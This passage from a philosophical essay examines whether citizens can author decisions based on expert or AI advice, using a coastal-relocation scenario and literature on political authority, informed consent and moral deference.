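In the cases so far, everyone has had some reason to defer. In a referendum, some voters will think the adviser is dishonest or incompetent, and if they lose, they will have to obey a law based on its advice.

Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how someone's better judgment can create a duty to obey. In *Authority and Justification* (1985), he argues that authority is normally justified when people follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. A captain entering a strange harbour already has reason not to hit the rocks. If she will avoid them more reliably by doing what the harbour pilot tells her, the pilot has authority over her on that matter. The pilot should base the orders on her reasons, and once given, the orders replace her own calculations about the route.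 This replacement is the practical counterpart of pre-emption as a rule for belief.

Raz's account does limit authority, since an adviser who pursues its own ends doesn't qualify. He also came to hold that on some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. But whether the pilot has authority depends on whether the captain would in fact do better by obeying him. If she would, her belief that he is incompetent makes no difference.

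It is hard to accept that knowing better gives people the right to rule when they can use force on a whole population. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2009) asks us to suppose that one religion is true and ours isn't. If knowing better gave people the right to rule, its followers would be entitled to rule us, although we sincerely doubt that they know better. Estlund thinks that such doubts can prevent expertise from justifying authority, even when the doubts are mistaken.

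Estlund says that a justification for coercion needs to be acceptable only to all *qualified* points of view, so not every doubter has a veto. A man who rejects political equality because he believes his race should rule holds a disqualified view, and the justification doesn't have to satisfy him. Estlund doesn't give a complete list of what disqualifies a view, which leaves it unclear how to treat a coastal resident who thinks that all hydrologists are in the pay of property developers. She is probably wrong, but she isn't obviously vicious or crazy.

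Estlund concludes that democracy's authority depends partly on its tendency to decide better than chance, as long as all qualified points of view can recognise that tendency. Settling every election by coin toss would be cheaper and would give everyone an equal chance, but hardly anybody thinks it would justify coercion as well as voting does. A more accurate method than democracy could still lack authority if reasonable people doubted it. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, considers a rival view, on which democratic laws bind us because everyone had an equal say in them. On either view, being the best available doesn't give an adviser the right to rule.

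Goodin similarly concedes that nothing in his case for deferring to majorities or Deliberative Polls justifies demanding deference from people who aren't persuaded by his arguments. His claim is about people who have judged for themselves that they should defer.

That restriction causes few problems in private life. If a patient trusts an AI system's advice about her back pain and her brother doesn't, she can follow it and he can see a doctor. But the country can't keep the coastal towns for people who distrust the forecast and move them for everyone else. Lovett and Zuehl try to answer the objection that no single voter decides anything. That objection applies most strongly to someone who loses her home because her neighbours believed an adviser she considers worthless.

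The majority can't answer her by saying that they trust the adviser. Lafont thinks they owe her a response to her actual concerns, however wrongheaded those seem. Scientists can ignore a theory that their field refuted long ago, because they only want the right answer. Citizens also have to justify coercing each other, and they can't choose whom they owe a justification. They needn't convince her, but they do need to give her reasons that she could examine and use against them if the reasons turned out to be bad.

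### The coast under these tests

The voters in version A are almost or entirely informationally blind about storm surges. They aren't reflectively blind, because they have reasons to trust the panel. They aren't politically blind either, because they deferred only on the forecast and weighed the towns against the costs themselves. If the forecast is sound, they would have believed it with full information too.

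The same conclusion holds for version B, provided that the AI system's good record on short-range forecasts is a good reason to believe its fifty-year forecast. That is a large assumption, but it concerns the quality of the evidence. Lafont's three senses don't require the adviser to be human or anyone to understand how it works. Estlund's objection doesn't count against version B either, because the AI system claims no right to rule, and the people who distrust it have to obey a law that their fellow citizens passed.

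The versions differ more in how well the losers can contest the decision. Suppose a resident asks why her town has to go. In version A, the panel might tell her that the shape of her bay funnels storm water towards the harbour. She can ask another hydrologist whether that is true, and if it isn't, she has grounds to reopen the case. In version B, the ministry can show her the forecast and the system's record. She has the same right to a hearing as in version A, and she can question whether the record is relevant to her bay, but nobody can tell her which step in the reasoning to challenge.

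The right to reverse the policy is the same in both versions, and in both it loses value as more towns are moved. Moving twelve towns in fifty years means moving about one every four years, so a parliament that changed its mind after twelve years could still save nine. To reverse the policy in time, people need an early warning that the forecast is wrong. Hydrologists could give one in version A, but in version B people might have to wait until the forecast starts to fail, unless an independent forecast contradicts it first.

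Political blindness becomes a serious danger if the AI system also recommends a plan. A record of accurate forecasts shows that the system is good at predicting storms, but not whether it would give up three old towns to save 20 lives and 2 billion over fifty years, or whether a particular voter would want it to. The panel in version A would face the same difficulty if it recommended a plan. But voters can question the members about their priorities, and Lafont expects political parties to help by turning expert knowledge into programmes that appeal to people with particular values. A voter could rely on a party she knows well to tell her whether a recommendation suits people like her. She could do the same with an AI system's recommendation if the party had some way to judge whether it suited them.

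One way to test whether the system tracks a voter's values is to change the stated priorities and see how its recommendation changes. If she says that only lives and money matter, it should recommend moving all twelve towns. If she says that keeping three of them is worth the extra cost and risk, it should recommend walls for those three. If it recommends the same plan whatever voters say they value, no voter has a reason to think it is tracking her values in particular.

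Another kind would adapt Goodin's example. Researchers could record the system's recommendations on a series of local questions and keep them secret. They could then bring together people who share the voter's priorities, let them study each question without the system's help, and compare their conclusions with the system's. But the overall rate of agreement could mislead the voter. Suppose the group considers 40 yes-or-no questions and changes its mind on 10 of them. A system that merely repeated the group's initial opinions would match its informed judgment on the other 30, or 75%, and would be wrong on all 10 where the group changed its mind. The voter should look at those 10. Matching the group on nine or more of them would be fairly impressive, since coin-tossing would do so only about 1% of the time.

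These results would give her some reason to expect agreement on similar questions, if the system behaves in real use as it did in the test. Whether it does is a separate problem. Relocating a coastline may not be a similar question, but she would no longer be in the position of the coin-tossing voter.

Her agreement with the recommendation after the system has explained it to her would be much weaker evidence. A persuasive adviser can produce agreement as well as predict it, so the comparison has to be with judgments that people reached without its help. The same problem affects the vote count. Lafont imagines a proposal that wins 80% of the vote instead of 65% because people with no opinion simply followed a citizens' assembly. The larger margin exaggerates support for the policy and makes it harder for opponents to keep fighting it. If millions of undecided voters asked the same AI system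 how to vote, a landslide might mostly reflect the number who followed its advice.

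## What the author of a decision has to understand

A voter can have good reason to expect that a plan suits her and still know very little about it. Lafont allows this, and according to premise 2, authors don't need comprehension, meaning knowledge of why a policy would work. But people also talk about understanding what they have signed or how a decision will affect them, and an author might need those kinds of understanding instead.

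### Mandate, outcome and mechanism

The author of a decision might understand any of these:

- the mandate: what she is authorising, who may act on it and for whom, and how she can get out of it
- the outcome: what life will be like if the decision succeeds, and if it fails
- the mechanism: why the decision would lead to that outcome

This way of sorting them is new here, and philosophers who write about consent use other terms.

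An architect's client can choose a house without knowing anything about beams. But if she approves drawings she can't read, and finds when she moves in that the kitchen gets no daylight, she could reasonably say that she chose to build the house but never chose a dark kitchen. If she thought she was only approving a sketch for discussion, and the builders started work because she approved it, she didn't decide to build at all.

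Surgery is similar. A patient who agrees to have part of her bowel removed needn't know how tumours spread. If she wakes up with a colostomy bag that nobody had mentioned, she decided to have the operation but not to live with the bag. And if she mistook the consent form for an insurance form, the surgeon had no permission to operate.

Suppose a legislator votes for a 600-page bill she hasn't read, because she trusts colleagues who sat on the committee that drafted it. She knows that it raises the pension age to 67, roughly who will have to work longer, and that a later parliament can repeal it. She couldn't follow the actuarial tables, but she still decided to raise the pension age. If page 412 also lets ministers sell the land registry, her constituents can rightly blame her for that, but it would be odd to call the sale her goal. Knowingly authorising whatever the committee had written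 would make her the author of a decision to trust the committee, but not of everything in the bill.

In these cases, ignorance of the mechanism seems harmless, but someone who doesn't understand the mandate hasn't made the decision, and someone who doesn't understand the outcome has made only part of it. These are intuitions about simple cases. Medical ethicists have argued about the question more precisely, because they have to say when a patient's signature counts as consent.

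### How much a patient must understand

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) distinguish consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules from consent in a fuller sense, which they call "an autonomous authorization" in their chapter on consent and competence. A hospital can have a properly completed form from a patient who authorised nothing in this sense. To authorise a procedure autonomously, she must substantially understand that she is authorising something and what she is authorising. As Millum and Bromwich describe the view in *Informed Consent*, she has to understand everything about the procedure that she would consider relevant to her decision.

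This standard requires a decision's author to understand the mandate and much of the outcome, but the mechanism only if it would matter to her. A patient who would accept chemotherapy however it attacked the tumour does not need to know how it works. So even a demanding theory of consent gives little support to the idea that a decision's author must know why a plan would work.

Many people who join clinical trials fall short of the standard. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) combined the results of 103 studies. About 76% of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 55% could name at least one risk, and only 52% understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Randomisation is arguably part of the mandate, since it concerns what the researchers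 may do. The proportion who understood had not risen in 30 years. Some participants may have known more when they signed, because a few of the studies questioned people years later.

Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, questioned Swedish men soon after they had decided whether to join a trial comparing surgery with radiotherapy for prostate cancer. Of the 80 who replied, over 80% knew that they could decline and that signing meant taking part in research, but only 12% gave the right answer about the trial's additional risks and discomforts. Most of these men understood the main points of the mandate but not an important part of the outcome. Sometimes people don't understand the mandate either. In a study by Krosin and colleagues, cited in the review *The reality of informed consent*, 85% of urban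 participants but only 21% of rural ones understood that taking part was voluntary.

If valid consent requires understanding everything on the usual lists, a great many trials have gone ahead without valid consent. Millum and Bromwich point out that few researchers or ethicists react as if this were true. They cite a panel of experts who agreed on a set of facts that people must understand before they consent to research with a biobank, which stores biological samples. The experts then learned that a third of potential participants didn't understand all of these facts, even after a second explanation and a retest. For several of the facts, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to exclude people who didn't understand them.

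In *Some limits of informed consent*, O'Neill argues that consent can never be completely specific, because one can always add more detail to a description. She also points out that consent to something under one description doesn't automatically extend to what follows from that description. At Alder Hey, a hospital in England, some parents who had agreed to the removal of tissue later objected that they had never agreed to the removal of organs. O'Neill says their objection was logically sound, even though organs consist of tissue. Likewise, someone who agrees to a policy has not thereby agreed to effects she doesn't know about.

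O'Neill thinks consent matters because it gives people reasonable assurance that nobody is deceiving or coercing them. She doubts that its importance comes from expressing autonomy, since consent procedures protect timid and conventional choices as much as independent ones. To provide that assurance, she recommends giving patients a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and a way to withdraw their consent where that is possible, as it is during chemotherapy but not after an appendectomy.

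On the coast, a voter in version A could keep asking for more detail, but in version B she would soon reach questions that nobody could answer. Her consent would still have some value by O'Neill's standard, but she would have one less way to check that nobody is misleading her.

### Telling people and making sure they understand

Millum and Bromwich argue that what researchers must disclose and what participants must understand are separate matters. In one of their examples, a drug has several risks. A researcher knows about risks A and B, tells the participant about both, and adds that there may be others. In a second case, she also knows about risk C but doesn't mention it. The participant understands the same facts in both cases, but his consent seems valid only in the first, so his ignorance can't be what invalidates it in the second. They think the problem is that the researcher controls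 his decision by withholding something she knows, has reason to think is relevant, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear.

On one account of informed consent, a participant has to understand much less than he has to be told. He must understand that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Consent changes what other people may do to him, so he needs to know what change he is making. If a patient lets a nurse "draw blood" for a test, both take this to mean a small amount from the arm. A nurse who took two pints couldn't defend herself by saying that he had agreed. But on this account he can give valid consent without understanding the risks or the purpose, just as someone can lend her car without asking where it is going.

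In the terms used here, valid consent requires a grasp of the mandate only. Millum and Bromwich don't think valid consent always makes it right to proceed. They imagine Billy, who is about to join an early trial of a brain implant for epilepsy. He stares out of the window while the doctor explains the risks, skims the form and asks no questions. Billy may know that surgeons will open his skull, and his consent may be valid. But researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions, and that duty gets stricter as the stakes rise, so it may still be wrong to enrol him. Beauchamp and Faden's standard would also exclude people with much less to lose. Miller and Wertheimer (2011), in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, object that the standard can keep people out of research even when joining would probably suit their preferences.

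The minimal standard is plausible for consent, which is permission for somebody else to act, but authorship involves more. The woman who lends her car decides to lend it. If the borrower drives to the coast to propose to his girlfriend, the trip isn't her project, although he couldn't have made it without her. When citizens set a goal, the goal is supposed to be theirs. If they know only that they have allowed a ministry to pursue some plan and that they can stop it, they have only given permission, like the woman who lent her car.

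### Deciding for other people

Patients also differ from voters because they consent only for themselves, while a majority decides for everyone. O'Neill says that informed consent is useless for choosing public health policies, because a country can't adjust the purity of its water to each person's choice. The consent requirement lets one patient overrule many physicians, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, but a coastal resident can't overrule the majority.

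A patient's refusal also has a special status, because doctors may not force a beneficial operation on him even if he refuses it after misunderstanding a simple medical fact. The coastal referendum has no equivalent of leaving the patient alone. A vote to stay keeps people behind walls that may fail, including people who wanted to leave, so a mistaken vote to stay can wrong others as much as a mistaken vote to leave.

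This is a reason to ask more of voters than of patients. Perhaps Billy may risk his own brain after a glance at the form, but if he were enrolling his daughter, we would expect him to listen to the doctor. On the other hand, voters can share the work of understanding. If one voter overlooks the effect on fishing families, another can bring it up at a public meeting, whereas only Billy can consent for himself. So the medical debate suggests that authors must at least understand the mandate, but it can't settle what else a majority must understand.

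### Reasons for the people who lose

One argument for requiring more rests on Lafont's view that a majority owes reasons to the people it coerces, and on the premise that nobody can give reasons she doesn't have. Lazar (2022) makes a related argument in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* about AI systems that officials and companies use to govern people, for example by allocating welfare payments or removing social media posts. He defends a publicity requirement, under which reasonably competent members of a community must be able to determine that those who govern them do so legitimately and with proper authority.

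Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of its choices. One of them orders a resident to pick up litter that she didn't drop. She cannot find out whether he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority over her. To avoid the same failure, governments that rely on AI systems must be able to explain their decisions. They owe these explanations primarily to the whole political community, because the community authorises their power.

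These explanations should cover the rules a system applies, the data it uses, whether it treats like cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and which people are responsible for it. Lazar's example is Robodebt, an automated system that sent thousands of debt notices to Australians on benefits. Explaining its decisions revealed that it averaged people's incomes, a rule it should not have applied. Citizens could see what was wrong with that rule without knowing how to program. Lazar says publicity doesn't require detailed explanations of how an inscrutable model works.

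He does think that opacity makes a community less self-determining. He compares such a community to someone who bases every decision on an astrologer's pronouncements and does well by luck. This person seems less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. But astrology is unreliable as well as unexplained, so we can't tell from the example which defect matters. If the adviser had been right about hundreds of similar decisions, and the person knew this, following the advice would look much more like ordinary good sense.

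The best reply to the argument from reasons is that second-hand reasons are still reasons. A voter can tell a neighbour who is losing her home that moving the towns should save about 850 lives over fifty years, and that the forecasters have a good record. The neighbour can dispute the record or deny that the lives saved justify the loss of her town. She can do this even if neither of them understands storm surges. (Moral judgments may be different, since some philosophers think people should grasp the reasons for those themselves.)

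Lazar discusses a similar objection, that most patients would prefer a treatment proven to work better over one that doctors can explain. He answers that medicine has advantages that governments using AI often lack. Doctors can test a treatment in controlled trials, and patients often have grounds to trust doctors, whose interests align with theirs. In version B, nobody can run a controlled trial of a fifty-year forecast for a coastline, so the record the voter cites is weaker support than a drug's trial results.

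The engineers could partly make up for this by rerunning the forecast for the neighbour's town with a deeper bay or a higher sea wall and telling her which changes would have saved the town. If the forecast barely changed when they doubled the height of the wall, she would have a strong reason to distrust it. These tests show what the forecast depends on, but not whether the real sea behaves the same way.

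The majority must be able to tell the losers what it has authorised and what it hopes to gain. It also needs some evidence that the forecast responds to the right things, but engineers can supply that. This argument doesn't require voters to understand the mechanism themselves.

### Noticing that the goal has failed

Authors also need to be able to revise their goals. Someone who doesn't know why a plan should work, like Matheson's man with his butter, may not notice when the reasons for it no longer hold.

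The reply is that people can often see that something has failed without knowing why. The architect's client can tell from her wet bed that the roof leaks. To recognise a failure, she needs an idea of what success would look like.

On the coast, success is harder to recognise. If the towns move and nobody builds the walls, nobody will see whether the walls would have held. But the voters can ask what the forecast implies for the coming winters. Suppose the official forecast gives a 30% chance each winter that the sea will pass a certain mark on the harbour gauge, and a rival forecast gives 10%. If winters are independent of each other, the probability that the water stays below the mark for ten winters is about 3% on the official forecast and 35% on the rival one. Ten such winters would therefore favour the rival by about 12 to 1. Anyone who can read the gauge could then see that something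 may be wrong with the official forecast, even without knowing how either forecaster works.

They can't work out what to do next from the gauge alone. The forecast may have been wrong about storms in general, or only about this harbour, in which case the other towns should still move. To find out which, somebody has to investigate the mechanism, just as the client with the wet bed needs a surveyor. In version A, the hydrologists could do it. In version B, the engineers could retrain the system or try another one, but they might not find out what went wrong.

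On this argument, people have to understand the outcome in enough detail to recognise early failure, and the mandate well enough to know how to stop the plan. Repairing the plan requires understanding the mechanism, but the person who understands it needn't be the person who set the goal.

### Endorsing what one cannot picture

A third argument is that people endorse little when they can't picture the result. If a party promised "a flourishing coast" and refused to say whether the coast would have any towns, its supporters would have agreed on very little. One might be voting for fishing villages and another for a nature reserve. O'Neill's point about consent adds a further problem, because a vote for the slogan doesn't extend to consequences the voters never considered.

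Medicine has a related problem with treatments that may change a patient in ways she can't imagine beforehand. *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy* treats this as a problem of understanding, and says many scholars don't think disclosing the details of a treatment is enough if the patient doesn't understand them. A doctor can list the effects of a psychedelic drug without giving the patient much idea of what taking it will be like.

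People make some of their most important decisions without fully understanding what they are choosing. A couple can't know what it will be like to have a child, and an emigrant may never have seen the country she is moving to. We usually still consider these decisions theirs. The couple know that they will have less sleep and money, and a person to care for over many years. The emigrant knows what work she hopes to find and that she could probably come home. That is enough for them to compare the choice with its alternatives on points that matter to them.

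This suggests that voters can reasonably be expected to know the features of an outcome that would change their votes, much as Faden and Beauchamp ask patients to understand what they would consider relevant. They don't have to imagine a relocated town street by street. A vote for "whichever plan turns out best" fails this standard because it doesn't describe a plan. People who cast it have chosen a method of deciding, like the legislator who voted for whatever her committee had written.

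The argument does not apply to understanding the mechanism, because two voters can have exactly the same relocated town in mind even if only one of them understands storm surges.

### When the outcome disappears as well

Premise 2 is therefore right about the mechanism but incomplete. People with warranted trust and control author a goal only if they also understand the mandate and the features of the outcome that matter to them. Ordinary delegation usually meets this condition, because clients, patients and legislators leave the mechanism to somebody else but can normally find out the rest by asking.

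Version B also meets this requirement, because the forecast is about things that people on the coast already understand, such as flooded streets and public money. They know roughly what living in a new town twenty kilometres inland would mean, and they know that a later parliament can stop the programme. As far as comprehension goes, the decision to move is as much their own as it is for the voters in version A. They lack an expert who understands the mechanism on their behalf, but that matters more for whether they can trust the forecast and correct it.

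A more capable system could leave people unable to understand the outcome as well. Suppose the ministry asks such a system to find the best future for the coast, and it recommends a plan that no human planner had considered. The plan would change where people live, how they own property, how they raise children and what work they do. The system predicts that they would be much better off in fifty years. When voters ask what life would be like, it answers truthfully, but so much would change at once that they can't tell whether they would want that life. A medieval villager would have had the same trouble with a description of modern Tokyo.

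These voters could still understand the mandate, under which the ministry would carry out the plan and parliament could end it. But if a fisherman asked what he was giving up his harbour for, they could only tell him that the system predicts people will be better off. They wouldn't know which early results should worry them, because they couldn't tell a sign of failure from a strange but intended step. If they voted for the plan, they would be endorsing whatever the system rated highest.

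Voters might do better to approve an AI system's plan in stages. If they can picture the first five years, they can vote on those, live through them, and then decide again. Each stage would be their own decision, but it is less clear that they would have chosen the society they ended up in. By the tenth vote, the plan might have changed their values, so that they approved of things they would have rejected at the start. That also happens in countries without AI, where no generation chooses the society its grandchildren live in. But here the system would have chosen the final society in advance, and the voters would have agreed only to the steps towards it.

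## Deferring to others about values

Eleanor has always enjoyed eating meat, but she has begun to see that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a friend she knows to be trustworthy and reliable. The friend tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it. Many philosophers find this odd, though they wouldn't if she had believed the same friend about the weather. Brick (2024) remarks in *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* that taking someone's word that it is raining seems just as good as walking to the window.

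Unlike Eleanor, the coastal voters decided for themselves how much a harbour town was worth, though they took the forecast on trust. Suppose one of them, Ruth, has studied the three plans and can't decide whether keeping three towns is worth 2 billion more and 20 more expected deaths over fifty years. She asks a retired judge she admires. He says it isn't, so she votes to move all twelve towns.

### The puzzle

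Ruth's deference is pure moral deference. Matheson's *What's Wrong with Moral Deference?* calls deference pure when the person who defers knows every relevant non-moral fact that the adviser knows. Eleanor's friend may know more than she does about how pigs live, and if so, Eleanor is partly trusting her friend about pigs. But Ruth knows as much about the plans as the judge does, and she is asking him only what matters more.

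The philosopher Sarah McGrath thinks moral deference raises a puzzle for moral realists, who hold that there are moral facts independent of anyone's opinion. If some of these facts are deep and unobvious, we would expect some people to be better than others at discovering them, and deferring to those people should seem no more peculiar than deferring to a scientist or a geographer. Yet moral deference does seem more peculiar.

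One response is that there are no moral facts to be expert about. Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, doubts that this solves the puzzle. Someone who thought there was no moral truth or justified moral belief ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who refuse to defer usually want to make up their own minds. Davia and Palmira, in *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, argue that moral deference seems odd because it is deference to an equal. If Eleanor's friend is no better a judge than she is, Eleanor has little reason to replace her own judgement with her friend's. That may be true of many friends, but it doesn't explain why deference would still seem odd if the adviser were clearly better.

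### Knowing that it is wrong and seeing why

Hills, who invented the case of Eleanor, thinks Eleanor lacks moral understanding. To understand why eating meat is wrong, Eleanor would have to grasp the reason, and Hills describes this grasp as a set of abilities. With these abilities, Eleanor could follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She could also draw the conclusion from the reason, identify the reason when given the conclusion, and do both in similar cases.

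Suppose somebody offers Eleanor oysters. If eating meat is wrong because animals suffer, oysters may be fine, since they may feel nothing. But if it is wrong to kill any animal for pleasure, they aren't. Eleanor can't tell from her friend's verdict which reason is right, so she would have to go back and ask.

Hills compares this understanding to know-how. It is hard to learn to swim from an explanation, and she thinks people likewise have to develop moral understanding through practice. She also thinks acting well depends on moral understanding. Kant described two shopkeepers who both give the correct change, one out of duty and the other because honesty is good for business. Hills adds a third who does so only because somebody told him it was right. He does the right thing, and he may mean well, but he isn't responding to what makes it right.

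Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, replies to Hills that a person can learn from a priest that lying is wrong and then tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. That seems correct, but it doesn't fully answer Hills. A lie is presumably wrong because of something about the lie, such as the harm it does to the person who believes it, and the priest's pupil may know nothing about that.

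A stronger objection is that advisers can give reasons as well as verdicts. Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, points out that if one person tells another that an act is wrong because it is cruel, the listener can learn both that it is wrong and why. Students learn physics from textbooks and lectures, and nobody tells them that the value of understanding is a reason to avoid textbooks. Hills could say that physics students also have to do the exercises, but this gives Eleanor a reason to keep thinking after she asks her friend and doesn't show that she shouldn't ask.

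Hills allows for exceptions. A temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one should not start. In the same way, people who judge moral questions badly may do better to find a good adviser and follow their advice.

### The risk of judging for oneself

David Enoch argues in *Moral Deference* that deference can be a duty because people must, other things being equal, minimise their risk of doing wrong. Suppose Eleanor judges moral questions correctly 60% of the time and her friend does so 80% of the time. Over 50 decisions, she can expect to act wrongly about 20 times if she relies on herself and about 10 times if she relies on her friend. The ten extra mistakes may hurt somebody else, in which case insisting on her own judgement would be reckless, even if it improved her understanding.

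Enoch still thinks there is something fishy about moral deference, and he explains it through the emotions that often go with moral judgements. A person can feel compassion for a particular pig in a crate, but being told only that something wrong is happening in the shed gives them nothing in particular to feel compassion for. He thinks people are uneasy about any opaque evidence in moral matters, and deference is just one example.

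Sliwa goes further and denies that moral testimony has any special problem. She argues that people rely on it all the time when they ask for advice. In one example, Susan's friends are playing pranks on a new girl in class, and Susan can't tell whether this is teasing or bullying. She asks someone else because she suspects she is making excuses for her friends. In other cases, people ask someone who is better at drawing a certain distinction, just as a junior doctor shows an X-ray to a colleague who has seen many more. Sliwa adds that thinking it over after getting advice may be a mistake, because a biased person can easily talk herself out of a good answer.

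She has a different explanation for each of the cases that seem odd. A man who phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his suit to save a drowning child is disturbing because he doesn't already know. Given that he doesn't, he is right to phone. Eleanor's mistake is to rely on testimony about a controversial question. Plenty of thoughtful and generally reliable people think that eating meat is permissible, and if Eleanor had happened to ask one of them, she would have formed the opposite belief. The same problem arises outside morality. When distinguished experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the question by picking one of them.

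This explains a lot, but it implies that if Eleanor could find out which of the thoughtful people was right, there would be nothing wrong with deferring to that person for the rest of her life.

### Answers without insight

Howell tests that implication by imagining an app called Google Morals, which answers moral questions the way Google Maps answers questions about streets. Even if its users know it is reliable, Howell thinks something is wrong with people who simply defer to it.

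He argues that this can't be only a lack of understanding. His character Urkel has studied ethics thoroughly and can explain and defend any conclusion once he has the starting points. But he has no moral intuitions, so he has to ask the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain. Ursula, another character, can't explain her moral views or follow a sophisticated argument, but she reliably does the right thing and has appropriate feelings about it. Urkel understands more, yet most of us would probably prefer to have Ursula as a neighbour.

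Howell concludes that deference separates a moral belief from the rest of a person's character. An honest or generous person has beliefs, feelings and motives that support each other, and deference can supply only the belief. People can learn from a knowledgeable friend that *Aida* is a great opera and still have no wish to hear it, just as they can learn that they ought to give much of their money to the needy and feel no inclination to do so. Howell says that they would be better people if they hadn't needed to ask, but not that they were wrong to ask.

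Hills objects that deference might be a first step towards the character Howell admires. A belief someone gets from a friend can fit well with her other beliefs, and she may later come to care about it. People can also be unmoved by beliefs they reach by intuition.

In *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, Knutzen argues that how people keep a moral belief matters much more than how they got it. Nothing is amiss if someone still believes what a friend told her twenty years ago about the mating habits of arctic foxes only because the friend said so. But there is something disappointing about it if that is still her only reason for believing that hunting the foxes to extinction would be wrong.

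Knutzen therefore defends a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can outweigh. Someone who has to act quickly and knows a better judge should defer, but she should normally think about the question afterwards. He allows that some people lack the capacity for this and that others have more important things to do. He traces the presumption to an ideal he finds in how we raise children. When a child hits another child, we tell him that it hurt her and ask how he would feel, because we want him eventually to make up his own mind. A parent may be a little disappointed if a child merely absorbs a correct moral idea at school.

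Knutzen's position is the most convincing of these. It is consistent with Susan asking about her friends and with Enoch's duty to avoid needless risks, and it explains why relying on Google Morals for a lifetime would still be a poor way to live.

### From one person's belief to a shared goal

Ruth's beliefs affect other people more directly than Eleanor's do, because Ruth's vote helps decide whether they keep their homes. Some of the arguments about deference become stronger when the decision binds everyone, and others weaker.

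Hills's point about explanations matters more here than her concern with the worth of a person's actions. A just law remains just even if half the people who voted for it were following advice, but the majority still owes reasons to the people it coerces. A neighbour can dispute second-hand reasons for believing the forecast. But if she asks Ruth why three old towns aren't worth 20 lives and 2 billion, and Ruth can only say that a wise judge thinks so, the neighbour can dispute only the judge's wisdom. Howell similarly remarks that someone who can't explain or apply her moral beliefs is less fit to judge others, or to take part as a citizen in a system that governs them.

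Enoch's argument is stronger here in one way, because a mistaken vote can wrong thousands of people. But it applies only when other things are equal, and here they often aren't. A resident may have a complaint if she loses her home because of values that she rejects and that her neighbours took from a man she doesn't respect, even if he was right. Besides, even if voters had a duty to listen to the judge, that wouldn't give him a right to rule them, as Estlund's objection to rule by those who know better shows.

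Sliwa's defence is of limited help with public goals because she thinks testimony can't settle questions on which thoughtful, well-informed people disagree, and choices between lives, money and old towns are often of that kind. Her examples do support another sort of deference, in which citizens learn from each other. People who have never had to leave a home town may underestimate what it is like, and they can reasonably take the word of people who have. Hills describes a similar case from the philosopher Karen Jones, in which a man called Peter opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. Jones thinks he should believe the women he knows when they call someone sexist, even if he can't see why. In her later *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that Hills's account can't explain why first-personal experience matters so much to moral understanding.

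Voters who learn in this way what losing a town involves still have to decide how much it should count. Howell's classification of moral deference helps show when they have handed that decision to somebody else. In derivative deference, an adviser applies values that the person already holds. Howell imagines someone who believes that she shouldn't lie and that she should honour her parents, and who asks a priest what to say when her parents ask whether they were good parents. The priest works out what her own values imply. In foundational deference, the person adopts the adviser's value, which she didn't already hold and which doesn't follow from any she did. Howell finds foundational deference more troubling.

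If Ruth has told the judge how much she cares about lives, money and old towns, and he works out which plan suits her, his advice is derivative. The goal is hers, much as a house is the client's when an architect has designed it around her wishes. If instead she had no idea whether old towns mattered and adopted his view that they don't, she has deferred on the choice of aims, which Christiano's scheme reserves for citizens. She may know what she is authorising and what life will be like afterwards, and she can change her vote at the next election, but the only reason she can give for wanting the result is that the judge thinks it worth having.

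This is a problem for premise 2, under which warranted trust and control are enough for authorship. Even if Ruth knows that the judge is reliable, the goal seems less her own than if she had weighed the towns herself. Knutzen's point about keeping a belief helps explain how it could still become hers. The relocation will take fifty years, so she has time to visit the first new town, talk to people who moved there and decide whether she agrees with the judge. If she and most other voters never do this, the country will be carrying out the judge's priorities with its citizens' permission.

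She may also need to settle the matter for practical reasons. If a river starts to threaten an old inland market town, voters who know only the judge's verdict on the harbours will have to ask him again, as Eleanor did about oysters.

### Finding a moral expert

These problems remain even if everyone knows the judge is reliable, and in practice it is hard to see how they could know this. Hills observes that there are no accredited or universally recognised moral experts. McGrath argues that we can't calibrate a person's moral judgement as we can other kinds of judgement, because we have no independent access to the moral facts. To check someone's answer to a hard moral question, we have to do some moral reasoning ourselves.

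Sliwa replies that this objection would count equally against trusting one's own judgement, which nobody can check independently either. It would also wrongly rule out trusting other people's eyesight or mathematics, since we can check those only by relying on somebody's senses or mathematical reasoning. She thinks a person needs only some reason to believe that an adviser is reliable on the question. For instance, the person may have seen the adviser judge well before, or may know that he has thought about the question and has no stake in it. Howell adds that someone can judge an adviser on questions she understands and then defer to him on others.

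These replies work fairly well for one person choosing an adviser, but less well for a country, because people with different values will score the same adviser differently. Suppose the judge has given his opinion on ten earlier disputes between safety and tradition. Voters who care most about safety think he was right about nine, and those who care most about tradition think he was right about four. Both groups have checked his record as Howell suggests. If he had been forecasting storms instead, they could have checked his forecasts against the same harbour gauge and given him the same score.

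Enoch's argument is vulnerable here, because deferring reduces the risk of wrongdoing only if the adviser is more reliable. Suppose Ruth would be right about 60% of such questions on her own. She thinks the judge is either right about 90% of them or, if he has a blind spot about old communities, about 30%, and she considers the two equally likely. Her best estimate of his reliability is then 60%, so she gains nothing by deferring. She could test a forecaster's reliability by checking past forecasts, but to test the judge's she would already have to know how much old communities matter.

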